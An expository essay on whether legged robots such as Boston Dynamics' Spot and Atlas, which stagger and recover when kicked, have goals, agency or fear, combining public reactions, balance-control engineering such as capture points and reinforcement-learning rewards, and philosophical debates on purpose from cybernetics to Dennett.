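# Does a robot that struggles to stay upright have goals, fear or agency? The puppet objection and the projection of minds onto legged robots

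## The kicked robot and the argument from its struggle

Legged robots can climb stairs and cross broken ground, but they can also fall over, so engineers put a good deal of effort into their balance. A common test is to shove or kick the robot and see whether it stays up. People who watch videos of these tests often react as though someone were tormenting an animal, because the robot staggers, steps about for a footing, and looks as if it wants to stay on its feet and is afraid of falling. Philosophers, psychologists and roboticists disagree about what, if anything, this appearance shows about whether the robot has goals, agency or feelings.

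### Spot and Atlas

The best-known tests of this kind come from Boston Dynamics, a robotics company that Google bought in 2013. On 9 February 2015, the company introduced a new four-legged robot called Spot, as The Next Web's *Boston Dynamics shows off new robot dog, dooms us all* (2015) reported that day. The two-minute video drew almost 3 million views in two days, according to Discover's *This New Four-Legged Robot Is Basically Invincible*. Spot weighs about 160 pounds and is about the size of a St Bernard. In the video it climbs stairs and hills, and employees kick it hard in the side as it walks through the company's offices. It lurches, catches its balance and walks on.

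A year later, on 23 February 2016, Boston Dynamics released a video of its two-legged robot Atlas. Darrow (2016), in *Robot Lovers Say ‘Stop the Abuse!’*, described the stir on social media the next day. In the video, Atlas wobbles through a snowy forest and rights itself after nearly falling. Then, as the technology site Motherboard recounts, an engineer knocks a box out of its arms with a hockey stick and slides the box out of reach several times. The engineers also knock Atlas to the ground, and it gets up without help.

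Boston Dynamics kicked Spot to demonstrate its stability and decent recovery from a momentary loss of balance, according to The Register's *NERDS KICK PUPPY 'bot in brutal attack*. The company gave its own reason in 2018, beneath a video in which a person obstructs SpotMini, a smaller robot, while it opens a door. The video's description, reprinted in Futurism's *Boston Dynamics’s SpotMini Is Really, Really Determined to Open Doors*, says that a robot operates more successfully if it can tolerate disturbances and respond to them automatically. A note adds that the testing "does not irritate or harm the robot". Boston Dynamics also describes crashes as an integral part of development, because the team learns about Atlas by pushing it to its limits and sometimes past them. After one tumble that looked catastrophic, a senior technician called the damage very minor and expected to finish the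 repair in half an hour.

The videos are also publicity, and Boston Dynamics chooses what to show. Axios' *Boston Dynamics’ inscrutable robots* (2018) reported that Marc Raibert, the company's founder, conceded that the videos do not show the robots' average or typical behaviour, and that one take had needed more than 20 tries. Arguments from the footage therefore rely on some of the robots' better performances.

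Many viewers sided with the robots. *I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020) reproduces tweets from the week of Spot's release. One person asked what the poor robots ever did to Boston Dynamics, and another felt sorry for Spot because it "looked so dog-like". In a tweet about Atlas, someone wished the company a happy bully awareness day. Boston Dynamics may have been the first firm accused of "robot abuse" over its videos, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics share their thoughts on falling bots*. The animal-rights group PETA told reporters that it would not lose sleep over the Spot incident and that kicking a robot was far better than kicking a dog, but that "most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate". CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* (2015) carried the statement in full.

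Hot Air's *Is it cruel to kick a robot dog?* (2015) reprints comments to CNN by Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield. As a roboticist, Sharkey admired the test, because robots usually fall over when kicked like that. He said the kick could be unethical only if the robot could feel pain, and that people attribute human qualities to all sorts of objects, and do so more when the objects are more lifelike. But he warned that a person who treats a lifelike thing cruelly is more likely to treat a living thing the same way.

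It is hard to tell how much of the outcry was serious. Küster and colleagues describe viewers as outraged, whereas The Register described "yowls of not-so-serious outrage", and a few tweets out of millions of views are too little evidence to settle which is right. Some sympathetic viewers were inclined to see feelings in Spot but did not accept that it had them. A Reddit user quoted by CNNMoney knew that Spot was "not sentient" but still expected to feel a twinge of guilt after kicking it. The Independent's *Robot dog* describes a moment when Spot "seems to cower" and says the whirr of its motors sounds a little like whimpering, but it attributes the cowering to projection and to the mechanisms that keep the robot upright.

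### The inference in steps

Nobody tweets in premises, but the thought behind "poor Spot" has a structure, and it helps to have it in the open:

1. When someone kicks or shoves the robot, it moves much as an animal moves when the animal is trying not to fall.
2. In an animal, movement of that kind is a sign that the animal has the goal of staying upright and that it is afraid.
3. What is a sign of a goal and of fear in an animal is a sign of the same things in a robot.
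4. So the robot has the goal of staying upright, and it is afraid.

Premise 1 is roughly true of the published footage, subject to Raibert's proviso about how the company gets it. Premise 2 combines a strong claim about goals with a weaker one about fear. A dog that scrabbles on ice is plainly trying to stay on its feet, and few people would dispute that it has this goal. Fear is less certain, even in the dog. A person who trips on a kerb often catches herself before she has had time to be frightened, so a quick recovery alone is weak evidence of fear. An observer who sees fear in the dog is probably also relying on other signs, such as its ears, its tail and what it does afterwards.

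Premise 3 usually goes unstated, but without it the argument doesn't apply to the robot. What something is a sign of depends on what normally produces it. Smoke is a sign of fire in a kitchen but of a fog machine on a theatre stage. The dog's scramble comes from muscles, nerves and a long evolutionary history. The robot's comes from sensors and rapid corrections, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a neural network trained in simulation handles balance in the current Atlas. The main dispute is whether this difference makes the robot's scramble unreliable as a sign.

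People also infer a whole set of capacities from one performance when they watch a robot dance. Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that people who see a humanoid robot dance wrongly assume it can do whatever a dancing person could do. These abilities come together in people, but an engineer can build a robot with one and not the others. Hurst was talking about skills, which anyone can test. Whether a robot can also perform like a person without having goals or feelings needs a separate argument.

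### A goal, an agent, a feeling

The conclusion mentions only a goal and fear, but premise 1 already implies that the robot is an agent, because saying it is "trying" means that the recovery is its own doing. A viewer of the Spot video can therefore come away believing that the robot has a goal, that it feels fear, and that it is an agent. These three beliefs require different amounts of evidence.

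Saying that the robot has a goal assumes less than saying that it has fear or agency. In a modest sense, a thing has a goal if its behaviour is goal-directed, meaning that it reaches the same end from different starting points and despite disturbances because of how it is organised. Engineers test this directly when they kick the robot from one side and then the other and watch whether it ends up on its feet. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1940s about whether passing such a test is enough for having a real goal.

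Agency takes more than reaching the same end in spite of disturbances. A human body does that when it holds its temperature near 37 degrees Celsius by sweating in the heat and shivering in the cold, but sweating is not something a person *does* in the way that she opens a window. *Minimal agency*, the weakest useful sense of the term, is acting on the world in pursuit of a goal, and it does not require language, reflection or feeling. An ant that drags a crumb back to its nest has minimal agency, whether or not ants feel anything. *Full agency* is acting for reasons that the agent can grasp, state and revise. A woman has it when she cancels a walk because of the forecast, can tell a friend why, and goes after all when the forecast improves. A viewer who feels for Spot need not credit it with full agency, and Spot's inability to explain itself does not show that it lacks minimal agency.

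*Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain or fear. A dog that yelps when someone treads on its paw is sentient if, as nearly everyone believes, the paw hurts. Sparrow (2023), in *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, counts thinking as well as feeling as part of sentience, and holds that today's robots "feel nothing". Amanda Sharkey, in *AI & Society*, points out that pain is only one mark of sentience, since sentient beings also feel pleasure and other emotions and have a subjective view of the world. Feeling is what matters for the kicked robot. A machine could plan its steps very cleverly, and falling over might still not feel bad to it.

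So a thing could conceivably have some psychology and no feeling, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, thought such things already existed. His example was the set of mechanical "mice" that the mathematician Claude Shannon had built. Putnam thought they had a psychology because psychological laws described their behaviour, and they even served as a model for a theory of conditioning. But he wrote that no one would contend that the mice were alive or conscious. Fear also requires more than sentience alone. A creature afraid of falling has a bad feeling about something that has not happened yet, so it must in some way register the fall as a danger.

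These attributions do not nest perfectly, since a patient who is paralysed during surgery can feel a great deal if the anaesthetic fails, yet be unable to act. But a viewer who watches the robot stagger needs more evidence to claim that it has agency than that it has a goal, and more still to claim that it has feelings. Its recovery from a kick bears directly on whether it has a goal. To claim agency, the viewer must also show that the recovery is the robot's own. To claim fear, she must show that being knocked off balance feels like something to the robot, which a camera cannot record.

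Psychologists use some of these words differently. In the research that Küster and colleagues build on, people rate how much mind a thing seems to have on two scales, "agency" and "experience". Agency covers planning, memory and self-control, and experience covers feelings such as pain, pleasure and hunger. A robot with a high rating may have none of these capacities, because the rating measures how people perceive it.

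### The puppet objection

According to the puppet objection, a robot's apparent struggle is no evidence of agency or feeling, because the struggle originates with the robot's makers or operators. A puppeteer can make a marionette stagger and cower, but the audience doesn't conclude that the marionette is frightened. Someone who makes this objection can accept that Spot moves like a dog and that such movement in a dog is a sign of fear. But she denies premise 3, that the movement is still a sign of fear when a machine makes it.

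The objection about legged robots seems to have no canonical statement, though several writers and speakers come close to it. A guest on Michigan Public (2017) said that pushing the Boston Dynamics robots was not cruel, because there was no artificial intelligence in them and each was "just a computer with legs". The guest denied that the robots had minds but did not attribute their movements to anyone else. Putnam describes and rejects an older, related argument, the "phonograph-record argument", according to which a robot only plays behaviour as a record plays music, so when we laugh at a robot's joke we are enjoying its programmer's wit. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* uses a puppet as the clearest analogy for the "perfect android" that the philosopher Susan Wolf imagined, a machine that passes for human while a programmer stays attached to it and sets its responses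 from day to day or even moment to moment.

The person who made the record is no longer involved when it plays, while Wolf's programmer controls the android throughout. Some real robots are close to Wolf's case. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) describes a two-legged entertainment robot whose operator uses what the paper calls a puppeteering interface to make it act shy, approach a visitor and stretch out its head for a scratch. Bystanders ask whether it can really see them. By contrast, SlashGear's *Watch Boston Dynamics' Robot Shake Off An Aggressive Human* relays the maker's claim that SpotMini operated autonomously once it had the command to go through the door. If that is right, an objector who calls SpotMini a puppet has to argue that its design plays the role of the strings. Defenders and critics of the objection disagree about whether design can play that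 role.

The puppet objection is about the robot, but it is easily confused with a claim about viewers, that they treat the robot *as they treat a puppet*. Theatregoers can grieve for a marionette while knowing throughout that it is made of wood, and the Reddit user who felt a twinge of guilt may have been in much the same state. Psychologists can test this claim about viewers with experiments, but neither claim settles the other. Viewers might respond to a robot as to a puppet even if it did have feelings, because they refused to believe in them, or they might believe that a robot had feelings when it had none.

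The viewers are engaging in *anthropomorphism*, the attribution of human or animal mental states to things. A driver does the same when she says that her car is refusing to start. People do this with very little prompting. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Versus Toasters* describes a study in which people faced only a moving stick and said that it was bowing, attacking them, hiding something or "purring happily". Noel Sharkey mentioned the habit to explain the sympathy for Spot. Many people use the word as if it meant a mistake, but calling a viewer's reaction anthropomorphism does not settle whether the robot is afraid.

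Pity for a kicked robot also varies with things that have little to do with balance. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), viewers of robot-abuse videos felt something like sympathy for an animal when the victim was a four-legged Unitree robot, while many who saw a six-legged "spider" commented on its engineering. An interviewee in Scientific American's *The NYPD’s Robot Dog Was a Really Bad Idea* observes that the Boston Dynamics robots people had pitied in the kicking videos got a very different reception a few years later, when the New York police used them. Police use does not change how a robot balances, so the strength of the public's pity is a poor guide to what is going on inside the machine.

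## Staying upright: passive stability, feedback and learned control

A standing robot is unstable, like a broom balanced on a palm, because most of its weight sits high above a small base. Once it leans, gravity pulls it further over, so something has to keep correcting the lean. Legged robots do this with a *balance controller*, software that turns sensor readings into joint commands that keep the robot from falling.

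### From the kick to the joint torques

A kick lasts a fraction of a second and leaves the robot moving sideways and usually turning. An inertial measurement unit in the torso measures how fast the body is rotating and which way gravity points, and sensors at the joints measure each joint's angle and speed. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, Poddar, McCrory and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for Unitree's H1-2 humanoid. The controller uses only these readings and its own previous command, with no camera and no sensor for contact or damage.

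The next stage is state estimation. To choose a step, a controller usually needs the body's speed over the ground, which none of these sensors measures directly. Many controllers estimate it from the leg that bears the weight. If the foot is still while the joint angles change, the body must be moving. This is difficult in a tumble because, as Poddar and colleagues point out, errors build up quickly and it is hard to tell which contacts to trust. Some learned controllers skip this stage. In *ZEST*, a joint project of Boston Dynamics and the RAI Institute, Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026) fed the raw readings and the previous command into a neural network. They suspect that the network can infer from these whether a foot is on the ground and how fast the body is moving.

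The controller then has to find a place for the foot, unless the push was small enough to absorb without a step. After that the motors have to move the leg there. The network on the H1-2 puts out a target angle for every joint 50 times a second, and a simpler rule at each joint turns the target into a torque:

torque = k₁ × (target angle − actual angle) − k₂ × joint speed

The first part works like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper that stops it from overshooting. If k₁ were 200 newton-metres per radian, a knee 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) short of its target would get a torque of 20 newton-metres, less the damping. This is *feedback*, because the measured difference between the actual and desired states determines the next correction. The torque changes the robot's posture, the sensors register the change, and 20 milliseconds later the network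 issues new targets. This cycle repeats 50 times during a one-second stagger.

### Where the foot has to land

In 2006, Pratt, Carff and colleagues, in *Capture Point*, set out a way to calculate when a pushed robot must step, and where. Their simplest model treats the robot as a single mass that stays at a constant height h above the ground, on a leg that weighs nothing. If x is the horizontal distance from the foot to the mass, gravity accelerates the mass away from the foot in proportion to that distance:

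acceleration = (g/h) × x

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. An ordinary spring pulls a weight back harder the further it moves, whereas this "spring" pushes it away harder. As long as the same foot bears the weight, one quantity stays constant:

E = ½v² − ½(g/h)x²

where v is the horizontal speed of the mass. (The rate of change of E is v times the acceleration, minus (g/h) times x times v, and the first equation makes that zero.) Now suppose that the robot puts a foot down a distance d ahead of its centre of mass. If E is greater than zero, the mass has speed to spare, passes over the foot and keeps going. If E is less than zero, the mass stops short and falls back the way it came. It comes to rest above the foot only if E is exactly zero, which means that ½v² = ½(g/h)d², and so

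d = v × √(h/g)

The spot at that distance is the *capture point*. For a robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, √(h/g) is about 0.30 seconds. If a shove sets the robot moving at 0.5 metres per second, it must therefore place a foot about 0.15 metres ahead of its centre of mass. At 2 metres per second, the distance is about 0.61 metres.

If the capture point lies within the area that the feet cover, the robot doesn't need to step and can instead turn its ankles to shift the pressure under its soles. If the capture point lies outside that area, the robot has to step, and if it is farther away than the leg can reach, one step will not be enough.

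The figures above assume that the foot lands at once, but a real leg takes time to swing, and the body gathers speed in the meantime. *Push Recovery of a Humanoid Robot Based on Model Predictive Control* (2016) gives an equation in which the capture point moves away from the point of support at a rate proportional to its distance from it. With h at 0.9 metres, that distance grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.30 seconds. If a robot starts directly above its foot, is pushed to 0.5 metres per second and needs 0.30 seconds to step, it must step to a point about 0.41 metres from its old foothold. A later step has to be longer, so a robot can look hurried simply because its leg takes time to move.

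Arm-waving has a mechanical use too. Pratt and colleagues add a flywheel to their model to represent a torso and limbs that can rotate. Accelerating the flywheel pushes the centre of mass the opposite way, which widens the capture point into a region where a step would work. They note that people get the same benefit from lunging forward or "windmilling" their arms.

In simulation, the H1-2's responses changed with the size of the push. It absorbed pushes of 50 to 100 newtons mostly at the ankles, bent at the hips for pushes of 100 to 200, and stepped for pushes of 200 to 300. Beyond that, it braced itself with its hands before returning upright. One network with the same inputs produced the whole range, so the robot needed no separate alarm to produce the more alarming movements that came with larger pushes.

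### From a weighted toy to a trained network

A roly-poly toy has *passive stability*, meaning that its shape and weight distribution alone return it to upright. Its centre of mass lies below the centre of curvature of its rounded base, so tilting the toy lifts its centre of mass and gravity brings it back down. The toy rocks until friction stops it. Nothing in it measures the tilt, and it would right itself even if nobody had intended it to.

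Walking is also possible without sensors. Around 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer built legs with no motors or computer that walked down a gentle slope. At each step the legs gained a little energy from the descent and lost a little when a foot struck the ground. If a small bump made one step too fast, the next impacts took away more energy, and after a few steps the walk returned to normal. A hard shove would topple such a walker because it cannot control where its foot lands.

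The hopping machines that Raibert built in the 1980s, before Boston Dynamics, could choose. He kept them up with a rule for how far ahead of the body to put the foot:

distance = v × T/2 + k × (v − desired speed)

T is the time the foot spends on the ground, and k is a number the engineer tunes. The first part puts the foot where the machine would keep its present speed, and the second moves it further forward when the machine is going too fast. For a machine meant to stay in one place, the desired speed is zero, so the rule reduces to speed times a constant. The capture point formula has the same form, but its constant comes from the pendulum rather than from tuning.

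Raibert's rule deals only with the next foothold. *Model-predictive control* plans further ahead. The software uses a model of the robot to predict the results of various commands over the next moments, picks the best, carries out the beginning of it, and then measures and predicts again. This works well while the model matches reality. Such a controller usually needs the parts of the body that will touch the ground to be specified in advance, so it has trouble handling a fall onto a knee or a forearm. Sleiman and colleagues compared a model-predictive controller from Boston Dynamics with a learned one, both on a simulated Atlas. The two were about equally accurate at walking, but the predictive controller failed at three of the six movements tested, including a roll on all fours.

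The learned controller is a *policy*, a rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does, here a neural network. Engineers train it by *reinforcement learning*. They let the network control a simulated robot, score the results, adjust the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, and repeat this many times. They don't specify where the foot should go. A learned policy can run less often than a predictive controller. On a small humanoid in *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025), the policy ran 50 times a second and the predictive controller 500 times. When the experimenters disturbed the robot under the learned policy, it first pulled back and then took two steps forward.

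The roly-poly toy and the passive walker return to their normal motion without measuring anything, while the other three use feedback. Whether any of the five has a goal is a separate question. The word "balance" covers all of them, and a viewer can't always tell from a video which kind they are watching.

### What the training rewards

Engineers who use reinforcement learning have to state as a formula what counts as doing well. Poddar and colleagues published theirs for the H1-2. At every moment of the simulation, the training software adds up these terms:

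| Term | What it does to the score |
|---|---|
| Height | Raises it as the centre of mass nears its normal standing height |
| Rising | Raises it for upward movement while the robot is below that height |
| Falling | Lowers it by the square of the downward speed |
| Steadiness | Raises it near the standing height and lowers it for bobbing up and down |
| Support | Raises it when the centre of mass is above the area of contact with the ground |
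| Capture point | Raises it when the capture point is within the area of the feet |
| Momentum | Lowers it for large, sudden forces and turning moments on the whole body |
| Hardware safety | Lowers it for excessive torque, joints pushed past their limits and abrupt changes of command |
| Posture | Raises it for an upright torso |
| Hands and elbows | Raises it for using them as support at suitable heights while getting up |
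| Survival | Adds a bonus for each moment that the trial continues and a penalty if it ends early |

The penalty for falling grows with the square of the downward speed, and "survival" means that the simulated trial is still running. Training uses these numbers to adjust the network, but the robot that someone later pushes receives no rewards or penalties. It doesn't receive the capture point either. A second network uses the capture point to evaluate the first one's progress during training, and this second network isn't used on the robot. The trained robot still steps so as to bring the capture point back under its feet, because training favoured networks that produced such steps.

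The engineers began training with simulated motors ten times as strong as the real ones, so that the network could discover ways of getting up, and then lowered the limits. Once the simulated robot was standing, they knocked it down again so that training covered the whole sequence. In 10,000 simulated trials from different starting positions, it got up 93.4% of the time, in about five seconds on average. A version without the balance measures or the staged training never learned to leave the ground, but this comparison removed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. The real H1-2 got up in all ten trials, although in three of them its joints began to oscillate afterwards and the team intervened.

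Other teams penalise damage more directly. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Unitree's smaller G1 humanoid with penalties for collisions, changes in momentum and sudden changes in force. They also set the target height for the base of the body at 0.8 metres, although it is at about 0.73 when the robot stands, because a target slightly out of reach discouraged slouching. They describe their aim as giving humanoids "a single instinct for self-preservation". The published method contains nothing corresponding to that instinct except the penalties and a few poses, taken from videos of people falling and getting up, which the policy was trained to track. The phrase alone might still lead a reader to credit the robot with a concern for its own safety.

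*SafeFall* (2025) splits the work between a network that predicts when a fall has become unavoidable and a policy that then takes over to limit the impact on vulnerable parts such as cameras and hands. *ROOF* (2026) addresses getting up beneath an overhead obstacle, and its reward also depends on how heavily and for how long the robot loads its joints.

### What controls Spot and Atlas

Boston Dynamics has published more about how Spot balances than most manufacturers do about their products, though it has not published the code. According to its *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, Spot's controller used to run dozens of predictions at once, each with a different sequence of steps, in less than a millisecond. It then scored them and used the best. Robots with this controller averaged hundreds of hours between falls.

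Release 4.0 of Spot's software added a learned policy that works with a predictive controller, so the robot needs to run fewer predictions in parallel. Spot's maker trained the policy in more than a million simulations, scoring it on how well it followed navigation commands without falling or bumping into things. When one of the company's test robots falls in a way that engineers can reproduce, they rebuild the situation in simulation and may train the policy on it. A Spot that slips on a wet floor doesn't learn by itself to walk more carefully on wet floors, and any improvement comes later in a software update.

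The same body can move very differently under different software. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) describes trained policies that ran the robot at more than 5.2 metres per second, over three times the top speed of Spot's default controller.

Less is settled about Atlas. Engineers prepared the movements for its earlier parkour and dance routines in advance, and a predictive controller and a whole-body controller together kept the robot on its feet. In *ZEST*, Sleiman and colleagues have since used learned policies to make the electric Atlas walk, crawl, cartwheel and breakdance. They trained a separate policy for each skill on the real robot, for flat ground that isn't slippery. Each policy's score included a fixed bonus for every moment the trial continued. These are research policies, and *ZEST* doesn't present them as the controller of the product version that Boston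 Dynamics (2026) unveiled on 5 January. Quanta Magazine's report that a neural network handles balance in the current Atlas is consistent with this work, but it doesn't describe the reward used to train that network.

Atlas also runs networks for tasks other than balance. Boston Dynamics describes one that takes in camera images, joint readings and a written or spoken instruction, and outputs commands for the whole body 30 times a second. People collected examples for it by *teleoperation*, controlling Atlas from a distance in real time through a virtual-reality headset. The predictive controller turned their movements into ones the robot could carry out, so the operators didn't have to work out every correction that kept it standing.

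### Flailing with nothing to fall from

Videos of Unitree's robots suggest that their most frantic movements do not come when a fall threatens. This is evidence against reading a robot's scrambling as a sign that it is afraid of falling, because a frightened robot should move most frantically when it is about to fall.

In early May 2025 a clip spread online of an H1, a humanoid robot 1.8 metres tall, hanging from a crane with two men beside it. According to Ngo (2025), in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, the robot suddenly began to thrash its arms and legs, knocked over equipment and drove the men back, until one of them got it under control by adjusting the support. Nobody has established the cause. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* reports a YouTube channel's suggestion that the tether, attached at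 the robot's head, upset its balance readings, so that it made large corrections as if it were falling. The article also says someone may have run a program that misfired. Unitree had confirmed neither explanation when the article appeared.

A second H1 thrashed in a similar way in July 2025, and this time someone involved explained why. VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* reports the account of Cix Liv, whose team was developing robots that people can pilot in fights. Liv said the team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground, and he called it human error. Fox News asked Unitree for comment but had no reply by its deadline. Liv's account calls for some caution because he was also asking people to make the clip go viral so that he could pay for repairs, but blaming his own team didn't make the video more sensational.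 His account is better evidence about the July incident than the YouTube theory is about the one in May, but we can't assume it also explains the May incident.

Liv's explanation makes mechanical sense. On the ground, a balance policy corrects the body's tilt by moving the legs. In the air, the same commands have a different effect, so an error can persist and the policy can keep issuing large corrections. The sensor readings may also be unlike anything in training. Sleiman and colleagues found that their box-climbing policy succeeded in every trial that began within the range of positions it had trained on and sometimes failed outside it. Without the H1's logs, though, this is only a likely explanation of how the flailing grew.

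Whatever caused the thrashing, the supports were already keeping both robots from falling to the floor. The thrashing endangered the people nearby and the robots themselves. A robot that is actually falling can look calmer. Xu and colleagues' G1 turns onto its side as it falls and cushions the impact with an arm, which looks much more composed than the H1 did on its crane.

The two also diverged when a G1 fell in front of a crowd in China. Landymore (2026), in *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*, reports that the robot lost its balance while performing and that a man, apparently its operator, tried to catch it. When it hit the ground, it flailed and struck him in the nose. Eren Chen, who shared the footage in February and says he works for another robotics firm, Booster Robotics, wrote that Unitree had trained the robot to do "whatever it takes to stand up after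 a fall".

That is possible, since a policy rewarded for getting up and not penalized for hitting bystanders could well behave like this, and none of the terms in the H1-2's published reward concerns people nearby. But Chen was commenting from outside Unitree, and Landymore's article contains no statement from the company. Landymore also notes that G1s in other videos often, but not always, thrash after a fall, which a single rule about standing up would not explain by itself. The footage does show that the wildest movements came after the robot had hit the ground, too late to prevent the fall.

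## Goals: whether resisting a push is aiming at something

Machines that correct themselves by feedback are much older than legged robots, and in the 1940s a group of scientists proposed that having a purpose means correcting oneself in this way. If they were right, a robot that recovers from a shove has a goal, whatever else it lacks. But a marble in a bowl also comes back when someone pushes it, so recovering from a push may not be enough to show that something has a goal.

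### Purpose as negative feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted one method for studying both animals and machines. They proposed recording what an object does to its surroundings and what the surroundings do to it, while ignoring how the object is built. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the idea grew out of war work in which Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

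In their terms, behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and a goal is a final condition in which the behaving object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. They admitted that this was vague and tightened it with *negative feedback*, which a balance controller also uses, in which the remaining error holds back movements that would overshoot the goal. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose in this sense, but a clock doesn't, although someone designed it for a purpose, because its hands aren't heading for any final state.

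A robot correcting a lean fits the definition well. It even fits Rosenblueth and colleagues' category of predictive behaviour, which they illustrated with a cat that runs towards where a mouse is going to be. A robot that steps to its capture point likewise responds to where its body is heading. The definition also allows for failure. Feedback with too little damping overshoots, corrects too hard and overshoots further. They compared this to patients with cerebellar disease, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. The patient is still trying to drink, and a robot that rocks itself until it falls could also have had the goal of staying upright.

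The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to nearly all of this in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He pointed out that their definition of behaviour covers any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, so a motionless object counts as behaving if other things move around it. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo that hits a ship also touches the hull and makes a loud noise, and we single out the hit as the goal because we know what torpedoes are for.

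Negative feedback partly resolves this worry, because the torpedo corrects deviations from its course but not from any level of noise. But the corrections that keep a robot on its feet also keep its torso level and its head at a certain height, and a viewer can't tell from the footage which of these is the goal. The published reward for Unitree's H1-2 humanoid has separate terms for several of them.

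In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car chasing a man to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis whether a driver or a mechanism was steering. Taylor thought it made a great deal of difference. His account of purpose included desire and belief, though in a broad sense: a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. On that account, someone who says that Spot has a goal has to show that it wants something, as well as that it keeps its balance.

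More than 30 years before this exchange, Perry's *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* restated a definition that falls between the two, which he had proposed provisionally in an earlier paper. Under this definition, an action has a purpose if it is determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation. Among balance controllers, a model-predictive one comes closest to meeting this condition, because it chooses each command by the result its model predicts. A roly-poly toy has nothing that could serve as an expectation.

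### The marble in the bowl

Other writers tried to define goals by the pattern of behaviour. G. Sommerhoff did so in *Analytical Biology* (1950), and the philosopher Ernest Nagel worked on the idea from the 1960s. For Nagel, behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach the same state from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistent* if the system adjusts to things that would otherwise keep it from that state. *Goal-directed systems and the good*, by Bedau, gives the example of mammals keeping their blood at about 90% water. When the level rises, the kidneys remove more water, and when it falls, the muscles release more. The behaviour of a robot that recovers from a kick on the left and then from a kick on the right is both plastic and persistent.

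A marble in a bowl also resists a push. Push it up any side and it rolls back, and after a few swings it settles at the bottom. If that were enough for having a goal, the marble would have one, but Nagel himself conceded that the term would then apply to nearly every process and be uninformative. Robots would also have some odd goals, such as lying on the floor. A robot that loses its footing ends up there whichever way it falls, and if someone lifts its limp arm, the arm drops back.

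Nagel's solution was to require more complexity, and Bedau argues against six versions of it. Requiring two independent variables excludes the marble but admits a pendulum on a rubber band, whose length changes with temperature. Requiring two independent forces that restore the resting state admits a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring the forces to be coordinated as well excludes the pendulum with the magnet, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood separately.

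Nagel later required that the balance between disturbance and correction come from the system's own structure and not just from the laws of nature. A steam engine's governor meets this condition because the spread of its arms no longer depends on the engine's speed once the two are disconnected. Bedau replies that a marble in a bowl meets it too, since the marble doesn't roll back if the bowl is shattered. To argue that complexity doesn't give a system a goal either, he imagines a pendulum with a rubber band that warms and cools with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. This pendulum is very complicated, but it has no more of a goal than a simple one.

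Rosenblueth and colleagues excluded the marble in a different way. They counted behaviour as purposeful only if it was *active*, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy. The marble returns on energy from the push, whereas the robot uses its battery. A passive walker is also excluded, because its energy comes from the slope. But their own example of passive behaviour is a bird's soaring flight, and a gull that holds its place above a cliff by adjusting its wings seems to be aiming at something. The source of the energy therefore probably doesn't determine whether behaviour has a goal.

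Bedau thinks that what the marble lacks is value: its return to the bottom does nobody any good. He asks us to imagine a creature whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The marble moves exactly as it did before, but its movement now helps the creature to stay steady, and the marble has become part of a goal-directed system. A legged robot would qualify in the way that he thinks a steam engine with a governor does, because its balance benefits the people who use it. The roly-poly toy might qualify too, since a child enjoys watching it get up. On this view, pushing a robot can't show whether it has a goal, because the answer depends on who benefits. (Whether a benefit to the users could give the robot a goal *of its own* is a further question.)

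The robot also differs from the marble mechanically, and this difference fits these examples better than complexity does. The robot corrects a reading of its tilt, and that reading can be wrong. If a technician mounts the sensor in the torso five degrees askew, the robot will tend to hold itself about five degrees off vertical and resist anyone who straightens it. The marble can't make this kind of error, because the slope pushes it directly. The kidneys, the governor and the torpedo are like the robot because each has a part that registers the error and could register it wrongly, whereas none of Bedau's pendulums measures its own displacement.

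This is a real difference in how the things work, so a line drawn there isn't arbitrary. But suppose someone fits a pendulum with a sensor and a motor that pushes it back to the centre, to nobody's benefit. Bedau would presumably still deny that it had a goal. Anyone who thinks the sensor and motor are enough has to accept that having a goal can require very little, and that we can infer little about what else is going on inside a robot from the fact that it has one.

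### Goals and the observer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we use physics and what the thing is made of. From the *design stance*, we use what it was designed to do. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett's view is roughly that a thing has goals if the intentional stance is a useful way of predicting it, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it has them.

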